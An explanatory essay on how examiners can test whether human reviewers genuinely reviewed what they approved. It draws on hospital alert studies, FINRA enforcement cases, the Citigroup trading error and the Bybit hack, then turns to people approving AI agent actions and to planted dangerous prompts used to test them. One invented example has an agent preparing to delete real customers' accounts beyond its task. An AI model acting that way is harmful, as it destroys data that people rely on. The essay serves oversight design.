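Hospital evidence gives only limited support to the idea that reviewers who close alerts quickly are simply good at the job. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) studied 66,049 appearances of an alert asking doctors at a Singapore hospital whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 72.5% of them in under three seconds. Interns and senior specialists took similar times, so seniority doesn't explain the speed. Repetition explains it better, since the average time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first exposure to 2.4 at the 60th.

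Some of that speed was reasonable, because the same warning came back whenever a doctor opened the patient's record until someone acted on it, and nobody needs to read the same text 60 times. But the doctor still had to consider whether this patient needed the catheter that day. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which senior doctors read only 17% of their warnings, while junior doctors read 78%, so an expert may be fast because he has stopped reading them.

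The examiner should base the minimum review time on the fastest competent reviewer she can find for the same kind of item, so that the test is fair to real experts. The log of look-ups is also fair to them, because even an expert has to open the customer's account to see what is in it.

Because some items are simple, each type of item needs its own minimum review time, scaled to its length. A duplicate alert may take two seconds, while a 30-transaction FID4025 report takes at least half an hour by Centeno's own estimate. A single minimum for the whole queue would either wrongly flag people who close duplicates quickly or miss people who skip reading long reports.

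If the examiner has the time for each review, she can count how many fall below the floor. From an average alone, she can estimate how many reviews are missing, as with Cigna's 100 hours, but she can't tell which ones.

When a reviewer leaves a window open without reading it, the log overstates the review time. This can hide a skipped review, but it can't make a careful one look short. Elias and colleagues excluded any warning that stayed open for more than ten minutes because they assumed the doctor had gone to do something else. An examiner calculating a typical review time can use a similar cutoff, or use the median, which a few very long times barely affect. Better still, she can ask whether the system records scrolling and clicks as well as opening and closing.

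A more serious difficulty is that the reviewer may have done the work before the log began timing him. If he read a printed copy of the report at his desk and then opened the electronic version only to sign it, the log might show five seconds after an hour's careful work. A short logged time rules out a review only if the review had to happen between opening the item and signing it. Before accusing him, the examiner should ask how he works and look for his notes, print records and activity in other systems.

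Records of what a reviewer looked up also help in judging long reviews. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what doctors did after opening 616 alerts in a system that didn't force them to respond at once. They went straight to the patient's record after only a third of the alerts. Half of the other alerts stayed on display for 15 seconds or more. Most of those would pass a minimum review time based on reading time, even if the reviewer had skipped a required check of the record. For alerts that only gave information, there may have been nothing to check.

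People who know they are being timed may also leave a review open just to add time. Rios and Deng note that response times work well in exams partly because pupils presumably don't know that anyone is watching them. Compliance staff may well know, especially if the firm has announced a minimum review time. The examiner should therefore start with logs from before the announcement, then check later logs for times bunched just above the minimum. If the firm requires 60 seconds and most closures come between 60 and 65, staff are probably waiting for the minimum to pass.

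A firm that uses review time as a warning sign should not tell reviewers the exact minimum, and should also check that they made the required look-ups. A reviewer can wait 60 seconds without doing anything, but to fake the look-ups, they have to find the right account and open the right trades, which is part of the review.

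## Initials and closing notes that say nothing

If the review times look plausible, the examiner can then read what the reviewer wrote. Sometimes this is only a pair of initials on a list of trades, which doesn't show what he checked or why he was satisfied. A closing note gives her more to test because she can compare it with the alert, the account and his other notes.

### A manager who signed for "no problems"

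In the early 1990s Sandra Logay managed a Prudential Securities branch in Chesterfield, Missouri. The firm required her to review the branch's order tickets, the slips that record customers' orders, every day and each broker's customer statements regularly. She signed a monthly checklist of these tasks while one of her brokers, Daniel Zessinger, was looting his customers' accounts. An SEC administrative law judge heard 16 witnesses and found that Logay had failed reasonably to supervise Zessinger (*In the Matter of Sandra Logay*, 2000). The ruling is an initial decision, which the agency's commissioners can review.

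One of the customers was Mildred Weir, a partially blind widow of 90 with Alzheimer's disease. Her life savings of $117,913 were meant to pay for her living expenses and, before long, a nursing home. In 18 months Zessinger made 109 trades in her account, worth more than $1 million in total, and lost about $67,000. Logay recorded on her checklists for June 1991, December 1991 and March 1992 that she had reviewed his accounts and found no problems.

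The evidence against her came from other records. The Weir account was on the firm's monthly list of unusually active accounts by April 1991, and the firm's procedures required her to make "substantive" personal contact with the customer. In July she sent a letter thanking "Mr. and Mrs. Weir" for their business, although the account belonged to a mother and her son. By the end of the year Zessinger had more complaints against him than any other broker in the office, none of whom had even two or three.

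Logay may have believed what she signed. The judge found that she had looked at the statements and missed the misconduct, and she had often accepted Zessinger's explanations. She also had reasons not to look closely, since she had received a bonus for recruiting him and he brought in more revenue than anyone else in the branch.

Some of her supervision was real, and the best evidence is the change in Zessinger's behaviour. In December 1991 the firm told her to watch him more closely, and she agreed to review his trade corrections and speak to the affected customers. Frequent corrections can be a sign of unauthorized trading. He made between 25 and 38 a month in the last quarter of 1991, but only five and eight in the next two months. In March 1992 she also found and reported a suspicious trade, which led the compliance department to discover that he was working with a stock promoter.

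An examiner checking a year of initialled order tickets can look for similar effects, such as a question to the broker, a cancelled order or a call to the customer soon after the manager initialled the ticket. A true date beside the initials also helps the reviewer, as it helped Peter Auzers at Wedbush.

An approval with no evidence of review can itself count against a firm. In a May 2026 settlement, FINRA found that principals at World Investments, a New Jersey broker, had approved more than 50 exchanges of variable annuities, which are insurance contracts whose value depends on investments. They did so without information the rules required them to consider, and "without any evidence that anyone had attempted to consider that information".

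### Nearly 10,000 alerts on one broker

J.P. Morgan Securities paid a $3.25 million fine in an April 2026 settlement that shows what can go wrong even when reviewers write a reason. From January 2016 to April 2020, one of its brokers had customers borrow money to buy large positions in risky bonds and preferred shares. He expected the income from these investments to exceed the cost of the loans, according to ThinkAdvisor's (2026) report on FINRA's order. Borrowing magnifies losses as well as gains. If a customer puts in $100,000 and borrows another $100,000, a 30% fall in the investments costs her $60,000, or 60% of her own money.

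The firm's monitoring system generated nearly 10,000 alerts on the broker's accounts. More than 2,500 were for over-concentration, meaning too much of a customer's money was in one investment or type of investment. According to Nicholson's *FINRA Fines J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25M Over Supervisory Failures*, supervisors closed many of the alerts with boilerplate responses without reviewing the individual customers. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Unauthorized and Unsuitable Leveraged Trading* adds that the notes lacked customer-specific details. FINRA's own summary left unclear whether anyone had dealt with the alerts at all.

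The alerts averaged about nine per trading day. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 45 minutes a day. The supervisors presumably had other brokers to watch, but this broker's alerts alone were not an impossible workload.

Stock phrases are especially weak as responses to over-concentration alerts. The same holding might be a small part of one customer's wealth and most of another's retirement savings, so a supervisor has to look at the customer's circumstances to know whether it is a problem. This broker's customers included some who were elderly, some with only a moderate tolerance for risk, and some who had never borrowed to invest.

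The firm's procedures called for supervisors to contact customers whose account activity didn't match their profiles, but supervisors often failed to do so, according to GRC Report's *JPMorgan Securities Hit With $3.25 Million FINRA Fine Over Supervision Lapses*. The broker needed customers' permission for each trade, but he routinely traded based on recommendations he had made to them weekly, monthly or quarterly. When people inside the firm raised concerns, the firm largely accepted his assurances that he had permission. It also let him withhold written margin-call notices, which tell customers that they must add money or have their investments sold.

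The firm also changed the recorded risk tolerance of dozens of his customers from "moderate" to "aggressive" without first checking with them. A supervisor could then have written that a risky position suited the customer's profile, and the note would have matched the firm's records. Zessinger had similarly marked "speculation" as an investment objective on retired customers' forms. When a man complained about the trading in his parents' account, Logay pointed to the form. The man replied that his parents were in their seventies and would never have chosen speculation. When a closing note cites a customer's profile, an examiner should therefore check who entered the profile, when, and whether the customer confirmed it.

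When markets fell in March 2020, margin calls forced customers to sell at steep losses. A phone call about an over-concentration alert could have given a customer the chance to reduce her borrowing beforehand. J.P. Morgan Securities dismissed the broker in September 2021, and FINRA later barred him for refusing to cooperate with its investigation. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings and declined to comment to ThinkAdvisor.

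### One-word verdicts, ready-made text and wrong reasons

A salesman at Great Point Capital, a Chicago broker, sent misleading emails about private placements. The firm's software flagged 130 of his more than 1,000 emails, and supervisors marked all 130 "compliant", according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*. They gave no other explanation. FINRA's summary says they marked "all of the emails" that way, which evidently means the flagged ones.

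The supervisors had time to review these emails. The failures ran from May 2019 to February 2022, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations*, so the 130 flagged emails averaged about four a month. "Compliant" gives the supervisor's conclusion without a reason. A supervisor could have disproved the salesman's claim to be an investment banker by looking up his FINRA registration. If the firm had required a sentence explaining why each flagged claim was acceptable, the supervisor would have had to check the claim or make something up.

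TradingBlock, a Chicago options broker whose legal name is AOS, Inc., required reviewers to explain their decision in a comment on every surveillance alert and to escalate potentially manipulative trading to two senior officers. Reviewers instead "routinely closed" alerts with a pre-filled generic comment, according to the settlement letter that FINRA accepted on 5 June 2026. A check for blank comment fields would not have caught this. The firm also had no procedure for monitoring the quality of these decisions.

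However, TradingBlock's most expensive failure was in its software, so better comments would not have fixed it. In January and February 2022, one customer made more than $1 million by spoofing in rarely traded options. The software missed him because it looked for orders cancelled within seconds of a trade, and he waited minutes. The firm paid a $210,000 fine for this and other failures, without admitting or denying the findings.

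SpeedTrader, a broker with about 570 customers, most of them day traders, often closed alerts with repetitive comments, according to FX News Group's *SpeedTrader fined for failing to reasonably supervise for potentially manipulative trading*. In many comments on alerts for spoofing and layering (a similar tactic using several orders at different prices), the firm blamed the stock for being "volatile" and "low float", meaning that few shares are available for the public to trade. A low float may explain why a stock's price jumps, but not why a customer placed and cancelled orders. If anything, such stocks are easier to manipulate because it takes less money to move their price.

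SpeedTrader's procedures directed staff to review each alert "independently" but didn't explain the word. A conscientious reviewer could have taken it to mean ignoring the customer's earlier alerts.

### Testing a batch of notes

An examiner can start by measuring how many notes are copies. She removes names, dates and amounts, then compares each pair:

*Similarity = words that appear in both notes ÷ different words that appear in either*

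"Reviewed trading, no concerns" and "Reviewed account, no concerns" contain five different words between them and share three, so their similarity is 60%. Because the measure ignores word order, it catches a reviewer who rearranges a phrase. It can miss notes that mean the same thing in different words, so she should also read a sample. She should group the notes by reviewer and type of alert, because a phrase that suits a duplicate alert may be useless for suspected spoofing.

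The examiner then checks whether the note contains a relevant fact that the alert did not display. Anyone can copy the customer's name and the stock from the screen. If the reviewer names the person on the other side of the trade, he must have found the name elsewhere, and the examiner can check both that it is correct and that he looked it up.

The stated reason for closing an alert should also, if true, make the suspected misconduct less likely. When Zessinger's customer Don Stice appeared on the list of active accounts, Logay rang him and wrote that he was "real pleased, Dan's a great watchdog". She had made the call, and the note was specific, but she hadn't asked him about his investment objectives, the speculative securities in his account or how often Zessinger traded.

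Finally, the examiner sorts the notes by customer, trader and broker to see whether repeated alerts changed the response. A reason that was adequate for the first alert may not be enough for the tenth. SpeedTrader contacted one customer several times about alerts and got no reply for months, but placed no restrictions on the account. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations* reports that SpeedRoute did not track alerts by trader over time, so it could miss two traders who consistently traded against each other, a possible sign of a prearranged deal. SpeedRoute also often accepted vague or repetitive explanations from its clients without confirming them.

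In an invented example, one reviewer closes ten alerts in a week. Each alert screen already shows the account, the trades, the rule, and the stock's volatility and float.

| No. | Account and alert | Closing note | Copied? | New fact? | Does the reason fit? | Earlier alerts considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, spoofing | Low-float stock, volatile. No further action. | Yes | No | No | First alert |
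| 2 | A, spoofing | Low-float stock, volatile. No further action. | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | A, spoofing | Volatile low-float stock. No further action. | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | B, wash sale | Reviewed. No issues. | Yes | No | No reason given | First alert |
| 5 | C, over-concentration | Reviewed. No issues. | Yes | No | No reason given | First alert |
| 6 | D, over-concentration | Matches customer's aggressive risk profile. | No | Yes | Partly | First alert |
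| 7 | E, over-concentration | Rang customer on 3 March. Very happy with her broker. | No | Yes | No | First alert |
| 8 | B, wash sale | Duplicate of alert 4, same two trades. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | F, wash sale | Other side was a pension fund with no link to the customer. | No | Yes | Yes | First alert |
| 10 | G, over-concentration | Third alert this month. Rang customer on 4 March. She is selling half on Friday. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

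Half the notes are copies. The examiner should reopen account A first because three spoofing alerts got the same irrelevant answer. Notes 4 and 5 contain nothing she can test, so she has to review those alerts herself. For note 6, she needs to know who recorded the customer as aggressive, and note 7 doesn't explain the over-concentration.

Note 8 is sensible on its own, but the reviewer gave no reason for closing alert 4, so nobody has explained the two trades. Notes 9 and 10 are good but still need checking. She can confirm who was on the other side of F's trade, look for the call to G in the phone log, and see whether G sold on Friday.

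### When standard wording is fine

Standard wording is often correct, and it saves reviewers from typing the same explanation all day. If a faulty price feed sets off 200 false alerts, 200 notes reading "price feed fault, confirmed with vendor" are better than 200 original sentences. Uniform wording also makes alerts easier to count and search. If a firm punished repetition, reviewers would soon vary their wording without putting more thought into their notes.

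When a high share of the notes are copies, the examiner should check whether the alerts were as alike as the notes. If a price-feed fault set off 200 alerts, she can confirm the fault once and check that each alert falls within the affected period. J.P. Morgan Securities could not have defended its over-concentration notes this way, because the customers differed in age, experience and willingness to take risks.

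A menu can combine standard wording with details that can be checked. The reviewer might choose "trades between unrelated parties" and then have to enter both parties' names. The software should leave those fields empty, because reviewers may accept whatever is already filled in, as they did at TradingBlock.

### When software writes the reason

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, weaken the tests of wording much more than menus do. Given the alert, the customer's profile and the account history, a model can write a note that names the other side of the trade, mentions the two previous alerts and gives a reason that fits. It can do this for 1,000 alerts without repeating a sentence. A reviewer could accept every draft unread, and the notes might still pass all four tests. Such a draft has the same weakness as TradingBlock's ready-made comment, because the text exists before the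 reviewer has done anything.

There is still a good case for using these drafts, because collecting the account history is slow, and a reviewer who gets an accurate summary can spend more time on whether the trading makes sense. The draft may also mention an earlier alert that the reviewer would have missed. But the note then mainly shows what the software found, so the firm needs other evidence that a person considered it.

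The firm should keep both the draft and the final note, with a record of who or what wrote each part. Changes to the draft can be evidence of thought, especially if the reviewer corrected a fact or reached a different conclusion. Changing a few words proves little, and an unchanged draft may have been right. Uncorrected errors are more revealing. A reviewer who signs a draft that names the wrong seller almost certainly didn't check who the seller was.

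The examiner can also rely more on what the reviewer did than on what he wrote. The audit trail may show that he opened the account and the earlier alerts before signing. The software needs its own user ID, or the model's look-ups will be logged as the reviewer's. Records held by other people are harder to fake: a phone company's log of a call, a customer's reply, or a trader's answer to a question. Consequences are also harder to fake, such as a restriction on an account or a holding that the customer reduced after the call.

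She can also ask the reviewer to explain a few recent decisions with the account in front of him but his note hidden. He may not remember every alert, and a nervous person can explain good work badly, so a poor answer should lead her to check the records before accusing him. A reviewer who can say which facts would have changed his mind probably understands the case, though he may have worked it out only during the interview.

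FINRA asked TradingBlock for evidence as well as a signature. A senior manager must certify that the firm has fixed its anti-money-laundering programme and attach a description of the changes and exhibits that demonstrate them.

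## What the reviewer was shown

A reviewer can spend enough time on an item, write an honest note about it and still miss misconduct because his screen left out the fact that would have revealed it. His sign-off is evidence only about what he could see, so the examiner has to find out what he was shown when he approved the item.

### Daily trade lists at Windsor Street Capital

In September 2014 a retired pharmacist in West Virginia and his wife, both in their 80s, moved bank shares worth about $197,000 to an account at Windsor Street Capital, a brokerage firm then called Meyers Associates. He had inherited the first of the shares in 1978, and the couple had never sold any. Over the next ten months, two successive brokers sold all the shares almost every month and bought them back within two weeks, usually charging commission on both the sale and the purchase. By the time the account closed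 in December 2015, the couple had lost about $95,000 and paid more than $100,000 in commissions. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Windsor Street Capital, L.P.* (2018) concludes that the trading had no purpose except to generate those commissions.

Windsor relied on supervisors to catch this kind of trading from a daily list of trades. For each trade, the list gave the account number, the stock, the quantity, the total amount, the commission, and whether it was a purchase or a sale. It left out the account's earlier trades, balance, accumulated losses and total charges, and how much risk the customer wanted to take.

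On 16 October 2014, for example, the list would have shown a sale of 20,000 shares for about $178,000, with a commission of 3.26%. On 28 October it would have shown a purchase with a commission of 3.63%. Windsor had a 5% limit on the combined charge when a customer sold shares and used the proceeds to buy others at about the same time. Each trade looked acceptable alone, but the two commissions added up to 6.89%. To notice this, a supervisor had to remember the first trade or go back to the earlier list. The list also didn't show that the couple had paid $200,025 for the same shares three weeks before the sale, so they had just lost $22,000.

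The panel did not accept that the lists hid everything. Most of the firm's trades were below $30,000 and a typical list had about ten trades, so a trade of $150,000 or more stood out, especially when the same account made one almost every month.

The missing history was also available in monthly reports on active accounts, which Windsor received from the firms that processed its trades. This account appeared in them ten times. The report for January 2015 showed that the account had paid $46,312 in commissions on eight trades and lost 16% of its value in five months. Windsor didn't require anyone to record a review of these reports, so its files can't show whether a supervisor ever opened one.

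Even the monthly reports became less complete. Windsor changed processing firms in early 2015, and the new one treated the account as new and restarted its totals. The new firm's June report showed commissions of $43,465, although the couple had paid about $94,000 since September. When a screen shows a running total, the examiner should check when the total started.

FINRA fined Windsor $500,000. Under the firm's manual, supervisors were supposed to check the daily reports for excessive trading, but a sign-off on one of these reports would have shown, at most, that someone had looked for oddities in individual trades.

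### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024), described what the trader saw next.

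Several fields on the screen gave the correct total, but the trader checked only one, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price of about $7,684. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used minus 1 instead. The field read minus 58 million, and the trader, who was expecting 58 million, carried on.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only 18 lines were visible, and the rest filled another 39 screens. Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, and the pop-up let the trader either override these or cancel everything. The trader overrode them without scrolling through the list. One warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the total value of the basket, but it showed only that the total "cannot be found" because market data was missing.

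The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the orders. The trader then saw a final confirmation box for the remaining 291 orders, which showed their total value as about $196 billion, and clicked "OK". Citigroup's systems sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later, and the firm lost $48 million.

The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed" and criticised Citigroup for letting traders override the warnings without reading them all. It said good pop-ups let traders pause and reflect before they place an order. The PRA also found that traders could easily "click through" the pop-ups. The fines, £27.8 million from the FCA and £33.9 million from the PRA, also covered wider failures in the firm's trading controls.

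This criticism is fair to the trader about the list of warnings, but it doesn't explain why the trader approved the final box, which displayed a correct total more than 3,000 times the intended one. A log of only the two clicks would make them look equally careless, though one followed a list that few people would have read and the other followed a short, clear statement of the error.

A team watching for disorderly trading also saw too little on its display. The software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team could have dealt with every alert on its screen and still missed most of the problem. The trader found the mistake first, by looking at a separate risk system that showed a fast-growing bet against European shares where the trader expected a large position in the other direction.

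### What the Bybit signers saw

The Citigroup trader's screen showed the correct total, but the executives who approved a transfer at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 saw a false description of it. Bybit was moving ether, a digital currency, from an offline "cold" wallet to an internet-connected "hot" wallet, and three executives had to approve the move. One of them, chief executive Ben Zhou, signed from his home in Singapore, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

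The executives' approval software, made by a company called Safe, showed them a routine transfer. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) quotes a post in which the exchange said the screen displayed the correct address. But attackers had tampered with the display, so the executives unknowingly signed a transaction that gave away control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed hackers working for North Korea.

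The signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware wallets, small separate devices that hold the secret key needed to sign and have their own screens. An investigator at the analysis company Chainalysis says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

Safe had already published instructions for this check. The user works out a short code for the intended transaction and compares it with the code on the device. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends calculating the code on a separate, secure computer, because the signing computer may be compromised. If the signers had done this for the transfer they intended, the codes would not have matched.

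The check was tedious, though. Safe's instructions had at least ten steps, some of which involved copying data by hand. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) says that few users, if any, routinely check a transaction in several ways, and that expecting this of ordinary people is unrealistic. That is a good defence for someone sending $50 to a friend, but a weak one for an exchange that had more than a billion dollars in one wallet and could have given the check to a trained employee. Zhou later said he should have paid more attention to this area.

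Requiring three signatures protects a firm if one signer is careless or dishonest. It gave Bybit much less protection because all three signers relied on the same false display. An examiner who finds several approvals on one item should therefore check whether the approvers had separate sources of information. Bybit's signatures were genuine and proved which transaction the keys had approved, but not what the executives believed they were approving.

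### Four questions about a display

The three reviews failed for different reasons, and an examiner can tell them apart by asking four questions.

| Question | Log entry that answers it | Windsor | Citigroup | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the necessary information available? | A record of the data the firm held at the time, including any failed feeds | Yes, in the monthly reports | Yes, though one price feed was down | Yes, through a separate check |
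| Did the screen display it, or only link to it? | A stored copy of the screen, marking what was visible without scrolling or clicking | Not on the daily list | The total, yes, but only 18 of the 711 warnings | Not on the approval screen |
| Did the reviewer open it? | Records of clicks, scrolling and look-ups | Unknown | The trader did not scroll through the warnings | The signers did not verify the full details |
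| Did the display match the action carried out? | A code for the approved action, a code for the completed one, and a fresh description made from the data | Yes, for each trade | The final box did, but the field the trader checked did not | No |

If a customer's history was linked rather than displayed and the log shows no click, the reviewer probably approved without knowing what it said, though he may have read it earlier or learned it from a colleague. A recorded click shows that the history reached his screen, but not that he read it.

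If the firm kept no copy of the screen, the examiner may be able to reconstruct it. She needs the version of the software in use that day, the reviewer's settings and permissions, and the data as it stood at the time. She can ask the firm to load the old item into a test system and open it in a window the same size as the reviewer's. A demonstration of the current system could mislead her. If the firm added a column for total commissions last year, for example, an earlier reviewer will seem to have ignored a figure that wasn't on his screen. Other facts, such as the customers behind other brokers' trades in Canaccord's wash-sale reports, were never on the screen, so the reviewer had to look them up elsewhere.

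### Keeping a copy of the screen

Reconstructing what a reviewer saw is slow and uncertain, so a firm should store a copy when he approves and link it to the action that followed. It can make the link with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and if the firm uses a sound method, nobody can practically find other data with the same hash.

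The procedure has five steps:

1. The software writes out the exact action, such as an order or a command, and calculates its hash.
2. It builds the display from that same data.
3. It saves a copy of the display, including which parts the reviewer could see without scrolling or clicking.
4. When the reviewer approves, it records his name, the time, the hash of the action and the hash of the saved display in a log that nobody can edit.
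5. Just before the action takes place, the system that will carry it out calculates the hash again and stops if it differs from the approved one.

An examiner can later recalculate the hashes for the display and the action. If the display hash has changed, someone has altered the saved copy. If the action hash differs from the hash of what the system carried out, the reviewer approved a different action.

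Matching hashes don't prove that the display was accurate. At Bybit, the executives signed the same transaction that went through, so its hash would have been the same before and after, but the screen described it wrongly. To find that kind of fault, the examiner has to generate a new description of the stored action with separate software and compare it with what the reviewer saw. It is better to do this before approval, while someone can still refuse. Safe now lets users compare a transaction across Safe's own wallet software, an outside simulation service and the hardware device.

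People who design digital signatures have worked on this problem since the 1990s, calling it "what you see is what you sign". A digital signature covers a string of data, but a person approves the way the data looks on a screen, and different programs can display the same data differently. For example, a contract might contain white text on a white background, or a date that updates each time someone opens the file. The signature would be valid even if the signer never saw the white text, or if the displayed date had changed since they signed.

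The Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the network that ether runs on, adopted the phrase as a goal in May. It now helps run a public registry of files that wallets use to describe transactions in readable terms. Catenaa, a website that covers cryptocurrency, notes that a well-formed but misleading file could still fool users. Outside experts can therefore review each file and sign off on it, which raises the same question of whether they really checked it.

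Stored displays contain customers' details and sometimes passwords, so the firm has to restrict who can open them. They can take up little space if the firm saves the text and layout instead of a picture, but it should save the text as the reviewer saw it. If his window cut off a long command after the first line, a log of the full command would make his review look better informed than it was.

### What the user of an AI agent can judge

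The same questions apply when a person approves an AI agent's action. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to delete last year's test accounts from a customer database. The agent instead prepares to delete every account created before January, including those of real customers. Whether the user can catch the mistake depends on how the software presents the action.

| Display | What she sees | What she can judge | What she can't judge |
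|---|---|---|---|
| One-line summary | "Remove old test accounts" | Whether she wants this done | Whether the command does it |
| Full command | An instruction to delete all accounts created before 1 January | Which accounts will go, if she can read the command | How many real customers that includes |
| List of code changes | Lines added to and removed from a clean-up program | Whether the new lines make sense | What the unchanged parts do, and what happens on live data |
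| Multi-step plan | Back up the database, delete the test accounts, send a report | Whether the steps are sensible and include a backup | The commands, which the agent has not written yet |

The summary describes what she asked for, so she has no reason to refuse it. Only the command shows that the agent left out the condition limiting the deletion to test accounts. A programmer would probably notice this, but a manager who doesn't know the database language might not. If the firm gives the review to the manager, it should show her the effects in plain language, such as "deletes 41,200 accounts, of which 312 are test accounts". The software can get those numbers by counting the accounts before it deletes anything.

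For some decisions, a plan is more useful to the reviewer than individual commands. Someone who sees 40 commands one at a time may not notice that the agent never made a backup, but a three-line plan makes the omission obvious. Approving a plan doesn't mean approving every command that follows, so an examiner who compares rejection rates for plans and commands should remember that reviewers are judging different things. The log should link each later command to a step in the plan and mark any command the plan didn't cover.

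It also matters who wrote the summary. If the agent wrote it, the user is relying on the account of the party she is supposed to supervise. Windsor's chief compliance officer did much the same when he accepted a broker's assurance that the pharmacist knew about the trading, without speaking to the pharmacist. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. Separate software that works from the command itself is a better source, though it can make mistakes too.

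An explanation of why the agent wants to act can help the user if it gives her something to check. If it says "These accounts have the label 'test'", she can look for the label, whereas "This is a routine clean-up" mostly gives her a reason to stop looking. A firm can test whether its summaries help by giving the same commands to two groups of staff, one group with the summaries and one without, and counting the errors each group catches.

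When an agent asks to run a command, the hash has to cover the contents of any program file the command runs, as well as the command itself. Otherwise, the file could change after approval, and the same command would do something else. The record should also include which computer and account the agent was using, since a deletion that is harmless on a test machine can do serious damage on a live one.

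### Too much on the screen

Reviewers can't catch what the screen leaves out, but showing them everything can also lead them to miss things. The Citigroup pop-up listed every warning, and the trader ignored the list. Canaccord's daily report on low-priced shares, which ran to up to 50,000 lines, had the same fault. A firm that adds every available detail to its screens may protect itself in a later dispute, because it can say that the reviewer had the information, but it may also make him less likely to find the important part.

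The reviewers in these cases needed very little extra information. Two more columns on Windsor's daily list, showing the account's total commissions and losses, would have revealed the pattern. The warnings at Citigroup were mostly of five kinds, so the software could have grouped most of them into five lines, each with a count, which would have fitted easily on the screen. It should also have shown the basket's total value at the top.

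Forcing the trader to scroll through all 711 lines would have addressed one of the FCA's criticisms, but people can scroll without reading, just as they can wait out a minimum review time. Citigroup made a more useful change by automatically blocking any basket above $4 billion, so that stopping an error like the $444 billion order doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing it. Its New York desk had used a similar block since 2013, and the FCA found that one in London would have prevented the incident.

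The screen should start with the facts most likely to change the decision: the size of the action, who it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and how it differs from what the person asked for. Other details can go behind a link, as long as the log records who opened it. Whoever chooses the first few lines has a lot of influence over what reviewers catch, and can choose badly, so the firm should record who designed the display and when it changed. It should also review the design whenever a careful reviewer misses something.

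## Approval rates, planted test cases and repeat reviews

A reviewer can have the right facts at the top of his screen and still approve every item. To learn whether he would stop a bad one, the examiner has to look at his decisions. The easiest thing to measure is his approval rate.

### Why a high approval rate settles nothing

Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts in August, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in the spring of 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say which weeks or users either number covers, so the rise may come from a change in the users or the prompts rather than from growing carelessness.

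Both figures also exclude anything users had approved in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. An examiner who sees an approval rate should therefore ask which items never reached the reviewer.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may well be true, but a very good reviewer could have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer who stops all 100 and, out of caution, also rejects 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of the requests. So does a reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random.

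| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Total rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 298 | 97% |
| Random | About 3 of 100 | About 297 of 9,900 | 300 | 97% |

The examiner can tell the careful reviewer from the random one by reading what each rejected. In a sample of 30 rejections from each, about ten of the careful reviewer's would be dangerous commands, while the random reviewer's would probably include none.

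An approval rate limits how many bad items the reviewer can have stopped. Someone who approves 97% of 10,000 requests has stopped at most 300, so if 500 were dangerous, at least 200 got through. To use this limit, an examiner needs an outside estimate of how many bad items to expect. Canaccord dealt in shares known for fraud, so examiners could expect bad items there, and years without an escalation looked wrong. An examiner will seldom have such an estimate for an agent's commands.

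A firm should not respond to a high approval rate by setting a quota for rejections. Staff who have to reject 5% of items can meet the quota by rejecting harmless ones.

### Why users reject more plans

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a single command. The higher rejection rate is decent evidence that people read the plans, since it is hard to object to a proposal without knowing what it says, but it is much weaker evidence that they notice danger.

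A user may reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature, uses a tool she dislikes or would take too long. Sometimes reading the plan makes her realise that she asked for the wrong thing. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, because the agent hasn't started work and can write another. Refusing a command halfway through a task, by contrast, interrupts work she wants finished.

She may also understand a plan better than a command, as in the example of the test accounts. Plans probably also contain far more to object to, so even a user who gives both the same attention would likely reject plans at a higher rate.

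To find out whether reviewing plans makes its agents safer, a firm could ask users to choose a reason whenever they reject a plan, and count the rejections that concern possible harm. It could also add a dangerous step to a few plans and see which users object.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

The second method uses planted cases, which are known bad items that someone puts among real ones to see whether the reviewer catches them. The examiner knows how many bad items were planted, so she can measure the share the reviewer catches. She can rarely do this with ordinary items because she doesn't know how many of them were bad.

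Anthropic used planted test cases to check people who approve an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

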